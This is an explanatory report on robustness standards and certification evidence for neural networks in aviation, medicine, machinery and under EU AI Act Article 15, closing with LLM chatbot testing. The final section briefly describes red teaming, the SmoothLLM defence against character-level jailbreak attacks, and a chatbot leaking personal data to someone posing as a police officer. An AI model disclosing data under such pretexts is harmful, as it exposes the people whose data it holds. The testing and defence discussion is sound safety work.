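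Collins also supplied the problem to VNN-COMP, the annual verification competition, so its scale is public. Ladner and colleagues list three networks of different sizes, all convolutional, meaning that they apply the same small filters along the whole input. In the stability questions, between 2 and 16 of the inputs change by 5% to 40%, and in the monotonicity questions they shift by 5% to 20%. These changes are large compared with most others in the competition, but manageable partly because so few inputs change. Even so, testing every combination of the highest and lowest values for 16 inputs would take 65,536 runs for each bearing, and would prove nothing about the values in between.

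In *Formal Verification of a Neural Network Based Prognostics System for Aircraft Equipment*, Kirov, Rollini, Di Guglielmo and colleagues (2023) made the task small enough by replacing each global requirement with many local ones, one around each point in the test data. They then combined abstract interpretation with simulations that look for counterexamples.

They did not measure how much could go wrong between those points, leaving that to future work. An applicant would therefore also need to argue that the test data cover the operating domain densely enough. MLEAP found no method for establishing that they do.

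EASA concluded that formal methods can help show stability, robustness and intended behaviour, but that the tools need to handle larger networks. Collins had an interest in the outcome, since Cofer's slides list "positioning Collins as a tech leader" in the area among the project's goals. But EASA took part and published the limits along with the successes. The estimator was also an easy choice for a first case, because it supports maintenance on the ground and does not control anything in flight.

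Proof attempts can be most useful when they fail. Cofer and two colleagues used Marabou, a verification program, to check a collision avoidance network from Boeing. Marabou confirmed that the network always turns the aircraft away from another aircraft flying in the same direction less than 2,750 metres away, but found that it did not turn away from an oncoming aircraft at the minimum distance. Engineers can fix such a defect before a flight test and record in the safety case how they found it.

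### Medicine: a different scanner, hospital or patient

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, published draft guidance on AI-enabled device software in January 2025. The 67-page draft covers the whole life of a product (Al-Faruque, 2025). It sets out what an application should contain when a device has at least one function that uses AI (Morrison Foerster, 2025).

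The FDA's guidance on AI-enabled device software is still a draft. The agency put the final version on its B-list, which is for documents it will publish if it has the resources, and *FDA AI-Enabled Device Software Guidance* (Chen, 2026) still described it as a draft in May. Companies follow the draft anyway because the FDA will review their applications. They may propose a different approach, since even final FDA guidance is not binding.

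Differences between hospitals in scanner brands, procedures and patients cause medical networks to fail more often than fog or attackers do. Zech and colleagues (2018) trained a network to detect pneumonia on chest X-rays from two hospital systems. The probability that it would give a random patient with pneumonia a higher score than a random patient without it was 93% on new X-rays from the same two systems and 82% on X-rays from a third. Their networks could also identify almost perfectly which hospital system an X-ray came from. This is dangerous when one hospital has more pneumonia patients than another, because a network can then improve its score by recognising the hospital instead of the disease.

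Makers therefore keep some sites out of training altogether and test on them. The FDA's draft also asks for results by subgroup, such as age, sex, site and the equipment that produced the data. An overall score can hide a problem with one scanner:

| Scanner | Patients with the disease | Cases the network finds | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brand A | 200 | 188 | 94% |
| Brand B | 50 | 43 | 86% |
| Both | 250 | 231 | 92.4% |

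If the maker had promised 90%, the overall score would pass. The 95% confidence interval for brand B runs from about 76% to 96%, so the network may be much worse with that scanner or just as good. The maker needs data from more patients before it can claim either. It also has to measure false alarms on patients without the disease, since a network that labels every patient as ill would find every case.

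Even a clear difference would not prove that the scanner was the cause, because the hospital with brand B may see patients at an earlier stage, when the disease is harder to find. Scanning the same patients on both machines would show whether the scanner was responsible. This is practical for ultrasound, but a second CT scan exposes people to more radiation. For CT, the maker can instead compare patients of similar age and disease stage, or scan a phantom, which is an artificial body part. A phantom reveals changes in contrast and noise but can't represent the variety of real patients.

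When a new scanner comes on the market, the network's maker may want to retrain it. The FDA's procedure for this is the predetermined change control plan. National Law Review reports that the agency issued final guidance on it on 18 August 2025. The maker describes in advance its intended changes, how it will test them and their risks. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can make those changes without a new application, as long as the new version passes the agreed tests. For example, the plan might require at least 90% sensitivity on 500 patients for each new scanner, with no loss on the old ones. The maker has to commit to a threshold before it knows the result, as the ISO/IEC draft of Part 3 also requires.

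DIN's *Guideline for the development of deep learning image recognition systems in medicine* (2021), also known as DIN SPEC 13288, applies at an earlier stage. It builds on a general guideline for image recognition, DIN SPEC 13266, and adds requirements specific to medicine, where a network might have to separate tumours from healthy tissue. The OECD describes it as a way for decision makers to learn what such a system could do and to estimate the effort and benefit. A hospital considering a project could use it to plan data collection. The guideline is still current, but following it does not replace regulatory approval.

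### Machinery: keeping the network out of the critical path

IEC 61508 is the basic standard for industrial safety functions, such as stopping a press when a hand comes too close. It covers electrical, electronic and programmable systems. ISO/IEC TR 5469, published in 2024, explains what changes when AI is involved. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024) is an identical national edition.

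ISO/IEC sort AI technology into three classes. Engineers can develop and check Class I with existing safety standards. Class II needs extra methods to fill the gaps in those standards, and no adequate methods are known for Class III. Most deep networks fall outside Class I because nobody can write down in advance what they should do with every picture. ISO/IEC also classify the technology by its use, from making decisions within a safety function to having no effect on safety, so the same network can be acceptable in one role but not in another.

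Suppose a factory wants a robot to slow down when a person approaches. If a camera and a neural network are the only protection, the safety case depends on how well the network performs with dust, welding flashes and unusual clothing. The factory could instead add a conventional laser scanner that cuts the power when anything comes within a metre. The network still decides when to slow the robot, with the scanner there to prevent injury. If the network misses a person, the result is some wear on the brakes, so the factory needs far less evidence about the network.

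This arrangement works only if the two devices don't fail together. Suppose the network misses one person in 1,000 and the scanner one in 100,000. If the failures are independent, both devices will miss the same person one time in 100 million. But thick dust could affect both at once. Safety scanners normally stop the machine when their window gets too dirty, whereas a network whose camera has a dusty lens may classify the room as empty. The engineers therefore have to test how each device behaves in dust, as well as how often it fails in clean air.

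ISO/IEC warn, in a report adopted by the Bureau of Indian Standards, that test evidence can also be lost if a network keeps learning in service, because its behaviour gradually moves away from what engineers tested. The report also covers virtual and physical tests, monitoring in service, and ways to limit a network's behaviour to a safe range.

As a technical report, TR 5469 contains no requirements. ISO/IEC are preparing a follow-up technical specification, TS 22440, in three parts: requirements, guidance and examples. BSI's *New Work Item Proposal* shows that the guidance covers AI inside a safety function, conventional safety functions that protect people from an AI system, and AI as a tool for designing safety functions. Comments on the committee draft of Part 3 of ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* closed on 11 April 2026. Until the series is published,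 a machine builder has to show compliance with IEC 61508, with TR 5469 as advice. IEC 61511, the related standard for process plants such as refineries, doesn't yet cover neural networks.

### Who decides, and on what evidence?

| | Road vehicles | Aviation | Medicine | Machinery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be satisfied | The maker's own assessors; in Europe also an approval authority | EASA, the FAA or another authority | The FDA in the United States | The machine builder, and often an outside certifier |
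| Numerical target for the network | None; each project sets its own | None; the applicant proposes one | None in general; the maker proposes one | None |
| Formal evidence | Possible for narrow claims | Welcome, especially for simple networks | Rarely useful | Possible; IEC 61508 already lists formal methods |
| Statistical evidence | Central | Central | Central | Needed where safety depends on the network |
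| Field evidence | Test drives and monitoring | Flight tests and monitoring | Clinical data from several sites | Physical tests and monitoring |
| Main AI document in December 2026 | ISO/PAS 8800, published and due for revision | Concept paper, Issue 2; rules and ED-324 still drafts | FDA guidance, still a draft | TR 5469, published; TS 22440 still a draft |

Three of these industries have numerical targets, but for whole systems or hardware. A failure that would destroy a large aeroplane must not occur more than about once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this through testing alone would take about three billion hours without a failure. ISO 26262 limits random hardware failures at level D to fewer than one in 100 million hours. IEC 61508 has similar ranges for machines.

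These targets are hard to apply to a neural network. Engineers can calculate how often a chip will fail from records of thousands of similar chips. A network that fails in low sun will fail again whenever the sun is equally low, so its failure rate depends on the conditions in which people use it. Suppose a network misses one pedestrian in 1,000 in low sun and one in a million otherwise. Its overall rate is about 21 in a million for a commuter who drives into the sun 2% of the time, but about 2 in a million for a driver who does so 0.1% of the time. A maker who quotes a single rate therefore has to state the mix of conditions used to calculate it.

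The same dependence limits how much evidence one industry can reuse from another. A supplier could sell one network for detecting people to a car maker and a robot manufacturer, and both could use the supplier's test results for blur and sensor noise. But the car maker also needs evidence about rain and headlights, while the robot manufacturer needs evidence about dust and welding flashes. Each must also show what its product does when the network misses someone.

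## How do robustness standards fit into the rules for trustworthy AI?

Standards bodies and legislators treat robustness as one of several qualities that an AI system needs, along with fairness, transparency, privacy and others, because a robust system can still be untrustworthy. For example, a program that ranks job applicants can give the same ranking for straight and crooked scans of their CVs and still discriminate against older people. Standards bodies and legislators disagree about which quality covers resistance to attacks, and this affects how a supplier has to organise its evidence.

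### Robustness in three general frameworks

ISO/IEC 25059 is a quality model, an agreed list of characteristics that people can use to specify and evaluate an AI system. It treats robustness as part of reliability. *Lost in Vagueness* (Tamponi, Prunkl and colleagues, 2025) reports that the standard's threats to robustness include unseen, biased, adversarial and invalid data, external interference and environmental conditions. Robustness therefore covers both fog and a sticker designed to fool a camera. A buyer can use the list to check that a contract doesn't leave out an important quality, but needs other documents, such as the ISO/IEC 24029 series, to test whether a system has it. A new edition of ISO/IEC 25059 was under development in July 2026, according to Portail Qualité.

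ISO/IEC 42001 (2023) sets requirements for an organisation's AI management system, meaning the policies, responsibilities and procedures with which it runs its AI work. The organisation has to assess its risks, set objectives, audit itself and correct what goes wrong. It can choose robustness as one of its objectives.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework in 2023. The framework groups an organisation's work into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. NIST treats robustness as part of being "valid and reliable" but discusses adversarial examples under "secure and resilient". The AI Act makes a similar division.

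| Framework | Fog, noise or a faulty sensor | Adversarial examples |
|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC 25059 | Robustness, as part of reliability | Robustness, as part of reliability |
| NIST framework | Valid and reliable | Secure and resilient |
| AI Act, Article 15 | Robustness | Cybersecurity |

### Why a management-system certificate is not enough

An outside body can certify that a company meets ISO/IEC 42001, and suppliers like to advertise the certificate. The auditor checks whether the company has suitable procedures and follows them. For example, a supplier's procedures might require it to test each new version of its toll-gate network in fog, record the result and have a manager decide whether to release it. Suppose the latest version gets only 60% of foggy pictures right, and the manager releases it because most customers are in dry regions. The auditor may find nothing wrong, since the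 company ran the test, recorded the result and gave a reason for the release.

The certificate also applies to the organisation, while robustness is a property of one version of one network. An auditor who visits once a year and checks a sample of records can't confirm that a version the company trained last week is robust.

A certificate still has some value, because a company with no procedure for repeating its tests after retraining will probably release a worse network eventually without noticing. But a buyer should also ask for the test report on the version it is buying.

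### What Article 15 requires

Article 15 of the AI Act applies to high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU Publishes Draft Guidelines On Classification Of High-Risk AI Systems* describes the two routes into this category. One is for AI in products already covered by EU safety laws, such as medical devices and toys, and the other is for listed uses in areas such as employment, education, biometrics and law enforcement. A program that ranks job applicants is normally high-risk, but a network that only sets tolls probably isn't, because a wrong bill doesn't endanger anyone.

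| Paragraph | Subject | Duty |
|---|---|---|
| 15(1) | All three qualities | Achieve an "appropriate level" of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and perform consistently throughout the life cycle |
| 15(3) | Accuracy | Declare the accuracy levels and metrics in the instructions for use |
| 15(4) | Robustness | Be "as resilient as possible" to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its environment |
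| 15(5) | Cybersecurity | Resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter the system's use, outputs or performance |

A crooked scan that makes the ranking program miss five years of experience falls under Article 15(4), while invisible white text that an applicant adds to a CV to get a higher rank falls under Article 15(5), which mentions adversarial examples by name.

Article 15(4) also covers feedback loops in systems that continue to learn. For example, if a hiring program ranks older applicants too low, the company hires fewer of them, and if the program learns from those decisions, it will rank them lower still. The provider has to reduce this risk as far as possible. Providers can also achieve robustness through backup or fail-safe plans, such as sending unreadable CVs to a recruiter.

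Article 15 of the EU AI Act sets no numerical thresholds for robustness. Under Recital 74, the appropriate level depends on the system's intended purpose and the generally acknowledged state of the art. *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment* (2026) includes this recital in its guiding questions for providers. Article 15(2) requires the Commission to encourage the development of benchmarks and measurement methods.

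### The legal analysis by Nolte and colleagues

Nolte, Rateike and Finck (2025), in *Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act*, explain that robustness in Article 15(4) concerns problems with unintended causes, while cybersecurity in Article 15(5) concerns attacks. Machine learning researchers use "robustness" for both and add "adversarial" when they mean attacks.

This division clashes with another EU law. The Cybersecurity Act of 2019 defines a cyber threat as any circumstance, event or action that could harm network and information systems or their users, whether or not an attacker is involved. A lightning strike that damages stored data could therefore be a cyber threat under the Cybersecurity Act but a robustness problem under the AI Act.

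Nolte and colleagues also examine the words "as resilient as possible", which are hard to reconcile with the "appropriate level" in Article 15(1). Suppose a provider can choose between two versions of its CV-ranking program. The first reads 97% of clean scans and 88% of poor scans correctly, while the second reads 93% of clean scans and 91% of poor ones correctly. Taken literally, "as resilient as possible" favours the second version, because it reads poor scans more accurately and its accuracy drops less from clean scans to poor ones. But if 80% of scans are clean, the first version reads 95.2% of all CVs correctly and the second only 92.6%. A sensible reading would let the provider weigh robustness against accuracy for the intended purpose, but no court has settled the question.

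Another difficulty is that Article 15 applies to systems, while researchers mostly test models. Suppose a model misreads 30% of crooked scans, but the system around it detects 95% of all crooked scans and asks the applicant for a new copy. If detection and misreading are independent, the system misreads about 1.5% of crooked scans. The model would look fragile in a laboratory even though the system may be good enough. A system can also be worse than its model, for example when a faulty scanner driver cuts off part of every page.

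No published reply to this analysis has turned up, but some later papers don't follow its terminology. *Assessing High-Risk AI Systems under the EU AI Act* (2025) lists adversarial attacks under technical robustness, along with data drift and component failures. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) cites Nolte and colleagues, but its section on misuse uses "robustness" to mean a system's ability to withstand deliberate attempts to get around its safeguards.

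In its instructions to the standards bodies, the Commission assigns Article 15(4) to the robustness standard and Article 15(5) to the cybersecurity standard, which supports Nolte and colleagues' reading. A proof of stability can serve as evidence under both paragraphs, while a good score on tests with random noise can serve only as evidence of robustness.

### How a standard gives a presumption of conformity

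The European Commission first asked CEN and CENELEC for AI Act standards in May 2023, in request M/593, before legislators had agreed on the final text of the Act. The *Commission Implementing Decision on a standardisation request* (2025) replaced that request on 23 June 2025 with M/613, which covers the same ten areas and requires the standards for accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity to be coherent.

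The robustness part is two sentences long and requires specifications that "comprehensively cover all elements" of Article 15(4). The accuracy part is more detailed and requires providers to select, declare and reliably measure suitable metrics. It defines accuracy as a system's capability to perform its task, so the share of correct answers is only one possible measure.

Standards in all ten areas have to address risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. Where applicable, they also have to include test methods and "objectively verifiable criteria". They have to reflect the state of the art, which the Commission defines as accepted good practice, so they don't have to include experimental proof methods.

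CEN and CENELEC send each draft to their national members for comments and a vote, a stage called the enquiry, and normally hold a second, formal vote before publication. Once the Commission has cited the standard in the Official Journal, authorities must presume that a system that meets the standard also meets the legal requirements it covers. Annex Z of each standard shows which clauses correspond to which parts of the Act. For example, a system that meets a harmonised cybersecurity standard is presumed to meet Article 15(5), but its provider must still show in some other way that the system copes with bad scans.

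The presumption can be rebutted, so an authority can still act against a system that turns out to be unsafe. Providers may also prove compliance without following the standard, but then they have to convince the authority that the tests they chose were adequate. If standards are late or inadequate, the Act allows the Commission to adopt common specifications, which give the same presumption.

In March 2024, the EU's Court of Justice recognised an overriding public interest in disclosing harmonised standards. The European Commission notes in the request that people may apply for access to the AI standards under the EU's rules on public documents.

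### How the robustness draft became a separate project

CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, the committee responsible for the AI standards, first planned a single "AI trustworthiness framework" for five of the ten areas: logging, transparency, human oversight, accuracy and robustness. In 2024 it declined to develop this standard jointly with ISO/IEC because of "the specificities of the European context", according to the European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) in *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 5* (2024). In February 2025 the committee sent the Commission provisional drafts of six standards, including the framework (ETUC, *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter 8*, 2025).

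By May 2025, the committee had divided the framework into parts, with accuracy and robustness in Part 2, prEN 18229-2. An early entry in DIN's *AI trustworthiness framework* describes "high-level horizontal requirements" and a method for adapting them to specific industries or applications. In Serbia, comments on a draft closed on 6 January 2026, according to *AI trustworthiness framework* (2025), an entry from ISS, the national standards body.

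The committee has since rearranged the parts again. Part 2 is now about transparency, as StandICT.eu's *AI trustworthiness framework* shows. Accuracy and robustness are now covered by two new projects, Part 4 and Part 5, which DIN lists as starting on 4 August 2026. Lists that still describe prEN 18229-2 as the robustness standard are therefore out of date. DIN's shop lists a draft of Part 2 for January 2027 under the old title, "Accuracy and robustness", but with an abstract about transparency, so anyone who orders it to read about robustness will probably get the wrong document.

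| Draft | Subject | Article | Latest known step | Planned publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| prEN 18229-1 | Logging | 12 | Enquiry began 28 May 2026 | 30 May 2027 |
| prEN 18229-2 | Transparency | 13 | Draft listed for January 2027 in Germany | No public date found |
| prEN 18229-3 | Human oversight | 14 | Under development in July 2026 | No public date found |
| prEN 18229-4 | Accuracy | 15(3) | Project began 4 August 2026 | No public date found |
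| prEN 18229-5 | Robustness | 15(4) | Project began 4 August 2026 | No public date found |
| prEN 18282 | Cybersecurity | 15(5) | Enquiry began 7 May 2026 | 12 January 2027 |

The committee has not published a reason for the split. One likely reason is that each of the five parts now matches one area of the Commission's request, which makes it easier to show which legal requirement each part covers. The split also lets the parts that are further along proceed without waiting for the slower ones. Work on robustness may well have been slow because the group lacked experts. In the undated StandICT.eu notice *Contribute robustness and accuracy requirements*, a member of the drafting effort wrote that the group was "urgently looking for experts" on both subjects.

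CEN and CENELEC have tried to speed up the work. CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* (2025) describes an exceptional decision that lets them skip the formal vote after a positive enquiry and deal with the comments in the next version of the standard. A mistake that a national body points out in the enquiry could therefore remain in the first published edition. CEN and CENELEC also set up a smaller group to finish the most delayed drafts. According to the law firm CMS, several committee members warned that the measures could undermine consensus.

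The process is also hard to follow from outside, as the changing titles show. On 27 November 2026, Ombudswoman Teresa Anjinho, who investigates complaints about EU institutions, called for more transparency in the development of AI standards (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

### The cybersecurity draft

Since no text of Part 5 is public, prEN 18282 gives the best idea of what European rules on attacks will look like. CEN-CENELEC groups the measures against each kind of attack under five verbs from the AI Act: prevent, detect, respond, resolve and control. For adversarial examples, the provider of the ranking program might train it on manipulated CVs (prevent), compare the visible text with the text in the file (detect) and send suspicious applications to a recruiter (respond). The provider could then correct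 the weakness (resolve) and limit how much a single CV feature can affect the ranking (control).

The draft also has clauses on adversarial testing, which cover the choice of relevant attacks, the design of the tests and assumptions about what the attacker knows. These assumptions matter because an applicant who sees only a rejection letter is a much weaker attacker than a former employee with a copy of the model. A separate clause covers acceptance criteria.

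If a technique is not reasonably attainable, providers can use another measure and justify it in the technical documentation. CEN-CENELEC also states that the document does not guarantee protection against all possible attacks.

The draft defines an adversarial example as an input with a small perturbation that causes significantly different and unwanted behaviour. The definition doesn't require an attacker, so a speck of dust on a scanner could produce an adversarial example. However, the introduction limits the document to attempts by unauthorised third parties, which suggests that such accidents belong in Part 5. The two drafting groups should settle this before publication. Otherwise, both standards might require a provider to test for dust, or neither might.

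Some providers may not need this standard for Article 15(5). Under Recital 77 of the Act, also included in *On the Challenges of Using LLMs in High-Risk AI Recruitment*, providers of high-risk systems covered by the EU's general cybersecurity law for digital products can show compliance by meeting that law's essential requirements.

### Why ISO/IEC 24029 does not meet the request by itself

The European Commission allows CEN and CENELEC to use international standards, fully or in part, that are compatible with the purpose and approach of the AI Act. ISO/IEC 24029 contains useful methods, but it has several gaps.

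The series covers only neural networks, so a bank that uses decision trees to assess loan applications is subject to Article 15 but can't follow it as written. The series is also about assessment, so it doesn't cover everything in Article 15(4). A provider that follows all three parts could still have no backup plan and no protection against feedback loops.

Its formal status is also weak. Europe has adopted only Part 1, the technical report. The Commission has not cited it in the Official Journal, so following it gives no presumption of conformity, although Tamponi and colleagues call it a harmonised standard.

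The series lets each organisation choose its own thresholds, so a recruitment company could base them on the cost of a bad hire and ignore the harm to applicants whom the program wrongly rejects. The Act requires the risk to those applicants' fundamental rights to be taken into account.

The Joint Research Centre (JRC), the Commission's science service, has assessed what the standards need. In an assessment cited by Tamponi and colleagues, its researchers called for guidance on acceptable thresholds for different robustness methods, depending on the context and risks. In *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act* (2024), the JRC recommended a small number of requirements that apply across industries, with sector-specific rules only where strictly necessary. It also wanted the general requirements to be "sufficiently prescriptive and clear".

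Tamponi and colleagues consider this combination hardly feasible because robustness depends so much on context. They compare two networks that diagnose diseases from images. One looks for kidney cancer in tissue samples, and researchers tested it against six kinds of attack at three strengths each. The other looks for signs of tuberculosis on X-rays, and different researchers trained it on images from a hospital in Shenzhen and tested it on images from the United States. Both studies measured how well the network separated sick from healthy patients before and after the change, but the tests had little else in common.

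The example shows that useful tests differ, but it is weaker evidence that the two products need different tests. The research groups studied different problems, but someone could also attack the tuberculosis network, and the cancer network may also be used on patients from another country. A general standard could require both providers to consider attacks and changes in the population, and to justify leaving either out.

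Such a standard would regulate the procedure but let the provider set the pass mark. Tamponi and colleagues therefore propose general standards, more specific standards for each domain, and a repository of tests and benchmarks that the standards organisations would update with providers' help. The repository would help a small company choose its tests. But its entries would be advice, so a provider that followed them would gain no presumption of conformity until they became part of a cited standard.

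### Deadlines after the Digital Omnibus

The high-risk rules were due to start applying in August 2026. CEN and CENELEC missed both of the Commission's deadlines for the standards, April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025). The delay was one reason legislators postponed the rules in the Digital Omnibus on AI, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of 8 July 2026.

Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates. Stand-alone systems in the listed areas, such as recruitment programs, must comply from 2 December 2027, and high-risk AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2028. Systems on the market before the relevant date generally come under the rules only if their design changes significantly after that date.

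The Commission proposed to link the start of the rules to the readiness of the standards and other support, but legislators chose fixed dates, as A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains. Article 15 will therefore apply to recruitment programs in December 2027 even if the robustness standard is not ready.

Part 5 may not be ready before the rules apply. The plans for the cybersecurity and logging drafts allow about eight and twelve months, respectively, from the start of the enquiry to publication. On the same schedule, Part 5 would have to enter its enquiry between December 2026 and early April 2027 to be published in time, and the Commission would still have to assess and cite it. This is possible because the drafters can reuse text from the old Part 2, but the cybersecurity draft reached its enquiry more than eight months late and the logging draft more than fifteen.

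The Commission's request expires on 28 February 2027, three months before even the logging standard is due, so the Commission will probably have to extend or replace the request. According to European Parliament Research, only one of the requested standards, on quality management, had come out by October 2026. A provider that wants to sell a high-risk system in December 2027 should start testing now and record why it chose its perturbations and thresholds, because it will need most of that evidence whatever Part 5 contains.

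### Who carries out the conformity assessment

The answer depends on the kind of system:

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Most stand-alone systems, for example in recruitment, education or credit scoring | The provider itself |
| Biometric systems, if the provider has fully applied harmonised standards or common specifications | The provider itself or a notified body, as the provider chooses |
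| Biometric systems without such standards, or with only partial use of them | A notified body |
| AI in regulated products, for example medical devices | Whoever assesses the product under its own safety law, often a notified body |

A notified body is an independent organisation that a member state has designated to carry out assessments. Under internal control, the provider itself checks its quality management system and technical documentation against the Act. It also checks that the design process and the plan for monitoring the product match the documentation. Then it signs a declaration of conformity and attaches the CE marking.

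The provider of a recruitment program therefore doesn't have to show its robustness tests to anyone outside the company before the program goes on sale. A market surveillance authority can ask for them later, for example after complaints from applicants. The CE marking on the program is the provider's own claim, and an employer who wants independent evidence has to pay for a separate test or require one in the contract.

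A late standard directly affects how biometric systems are assessed. A company that sells face identification can assess its own product only if harmonised standards or common specifications cover the requirements and it has applied them in full. If neither covers Article 15(4), the company has to use a notified body, even if its cybersecurity work fully follows prEN 18282. Notified bodies would also have no agreed European test for robustness, so two of them could reasonably ask the same company for different evidence.

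Under some product laws, a manufacturer that applies harmonised standards may assess its own product. Self-assessment does not take the product out of the high-risk category, so the manufacturer still has to meet Article 15. Mondaq reports that the Commission confirmed this in its draft guidelines from May 2026, although some companies had hoped to avoid the high-risk rules this way.

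## Do the standards cover large language models and agents?

The ISO/IEC 24029 series formally covers large language models, the neural networks behind chatbots. Part 2 (ISO/IEC, 2023) defines transformers, the design that nearly all current language models use. But most of the methods in the series work best with a narrow range of inputs and one correct output, which chatbots don't have.

### One question in many wordings

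Suppose the toll operator adds a chatbot to its website. A driver types, "I went through on Sunday without paying. How long do I have before I'm fined?" The correct answer is 15 days. Another driver types, "how many days til fine, missed sundays toll". A robust chatbot gives both drivers the same information.

The operator first has to describe the domain of use. ISO/IEC points out that there are infinitely many valid English sentences, and suggests using attributes with limits, such as a maximum sentence length. The operator might choose English questions about tolls of up to 20 tokens, which are words or parts of words. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁹⁴ strings of exactly 20 tokens, so the limit makes the domain finite but no easier to cover. Whether a question is about tolls is also hard to measure. People can type anything into a text box, including a medical question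 or a request for a poem, whereas a gate camera only photographs the road. The operator has to decide how the chatbot should respond to these inputs and test that too.

An operator that rents a language model also usually can't check whether the training data represent the questions its drivers ask, because the developer rarely publishes the training text.

Stability is harder to apply because ISO/IEC's draft of Part 3 defines it as the ability to produce "invariant output" under specified perturbations. Under a literal reading, a chatbot fails if it tells one driver "You have 15 days" and another "Pay within 15 days to avoid a fine". Many chatbots choose their words partly at random, so they can fail even when the question stays the same. The draft's definition of sensitivity is more useful because it allows outputs to vary within a "neighborhood", but someone still has to decide which answers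 are close enough.

One solution is to compare verdicts instead of wordings. Let *g* be 1 if an answer gives the correct deadline and contains no false statement, and 0 otherwise. If *f(q)* is the chatbot's answer to question *q*, and *R(q)* is a set of rewordings with the same meaning, the requirement becomes:

*g*(*f(q′)*) = 1 for every *q′* in *R(q)*

Both *g* and *R(q)* depend on human judgement. "How long do I have before the fine goes up?" looks much like the original question but has a different answer, so it doesn't belong in *R(q)*. Testers often have a second language model grade the answers because human graders are slow and expensive. If that model misses one wrong answer in five and raises no false alarms, a measured failure rate of 2% means a true rate of 2.5%. It may miss more if it tends to make the same mistakes as the chatbot.

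The tester also needs to ask the original question many times. If the chatbot answers it correctly in 97% of 1,000 attempts but answers only 91% of 1,000 rewordings correctly, rewording lowers accuracy by about six percentage points. Without the repeated attempts, the tester might blame the wording for mistakes that the chatbot makes anyway.

A single threshold rarely suits a chatbot, because some of its mistakes are much more harmful than others. Telling a driver that the deadline is 14 days does little harm, but saying 50 days leads to a fine, and giving out another driver's address is far worse. The operator could accept wrong deadlines in up to 2% of answers but set a much lower limit for leaks of personal data.

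### What testers can prove or estimate

Verification programs are still far from proving anything about a whole chatbot. A language model with eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards, is about 100,000 times larger than the vision transformers that were very hard to verify in the 2026 competition. We found no published robustness proof for a language model of that size.

A tester can check a small set of rewordings without a verification program, though. If five words in the driver's question each have three acceptable synonyms, there are 4⁵ = 1,024 versions, including the original. The tester can switch off the model's random choice of words, run all 1,024 and check every answer. The result is as good as a proof for that set, on that version of the software and hardware, however large the model is. It doesn't cover other phrasings or typing errors.

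Sampling can cover more varied wordings. Suppose the tester draws 300 rewordings at random from a large collection and the chatbot gets four wrong. The measured failure rate is 1.3%, and the tester can be 95% confident that the rate for the whole collection is below about 3%. With a threshold of 2%, the chatbot would pass under the Part 3 draft but not under a rule that uses that upper limit.

This calculation works for a model of any size and needs only API access, but the limit applies only to questions like those in the collection. If a language model wrote the rewordings, they may be much tidier than what drivers type on their phones. The tester also has to repeat the work whenever the supplier changes the model, which can happen without the operator noticing.

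Some defences use sampling too. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025) describes SmoothLLM, which runs a model on several randomly altered copies of a prompt and combines the results. Suppose an attack depends on an exact string of characters and still works in each altered copy with a probability of 30%, independently of the others. With ten copies and a majority vote, it succeeds only about 5% of the time. An attack that relies on persuasion would still work after a few characters changed, so the calculation doesn't apply to it. The defence also multiplies the computation needed for each answer and may make the answers worse.

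### Newer guidance for testing and security

Several newer documents deal more directly with these systems. ISO/IEC (2025) published an overview of AI testing, TS 42119-2, in a series that will also cover red teaming (deliberately trying to make a system misbehave) and text-generating systems. ETSI's *Baseline Cyber Security Requirements for AI Models and Systems* (EN 304 223, 2025) and NIST's AI 100-2, a report by Vassilev and colleagues, cover security. MLCommons, an industry consortium, runs AILuminate, a safety benchmark for chat models.

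| Document | What it covers | For whom | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-2 | How to choose tests for any AI system according to its risks | Testers, developers and test managers | Published |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-7 | Red teaming of any AI system | People who plan, carry out or report red teaming | In development |
| ISO/IEC TS 42119-8 | Quality and safety of systems that answer text prompts with text | Companies that build or use such systems | In development |
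| ETSI EN 304 223 | Security from design to disposal | Developers, system operators and data custodians | Published |
| NIST AI 100-2 | Names and descriptions of attacks and defences | People who design, deploy, evaluate or govern AI | Published, voluntary |
| AILuminate | Share of unsafe answers to hazardous prompts | Developers and buyers of chat models | Available |

TS 42119-2 applies the ISO/IEC/IEEE 29119 series on software testing to AI. Testers rank risks by likelihood and severity, then choose tests for them. The specification adds data quality testing and model testing to the usual levels of testing. If a system contains several models, each is tested separately. The toll operator's chatbot might have one model that finds the relevant rule, another that writes the answer and a third that blocks offensive replies. Testing them separately could show which one caused a wrong deadline.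 Testers would still need to test the whole chatbot to measure how often it gives drivers a wrong deadline.

ISO/IEC's proposal for Part 8 treats text generators separately because their output is "less bounded and predictable" than that of other AI. It combines benchmarking, which scores a system against criteria set in advance, with red teaming, in which people or other models search for weaknesses. A benchmark can estimate how often the chatbot gets deadlines wrong, while a red team may discover a problem the benchmark doesn't cover, such as the chatbot revealing personal data to someone who pretends to be a police officer. But the number of weaknesses a red team finds depends on its skill and time, so that number is a poor basis for comparing two products.

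ISO/IEC doesn't plan to specify quantities such as a minimum number of prompts. One laboratory could therefore follow Part 8 with 200 prompts and another with 20,000, and the strength of their conclusions would be very different. The proposal also limits red teaming to attacks through prompts, which excludes poisoned training data.

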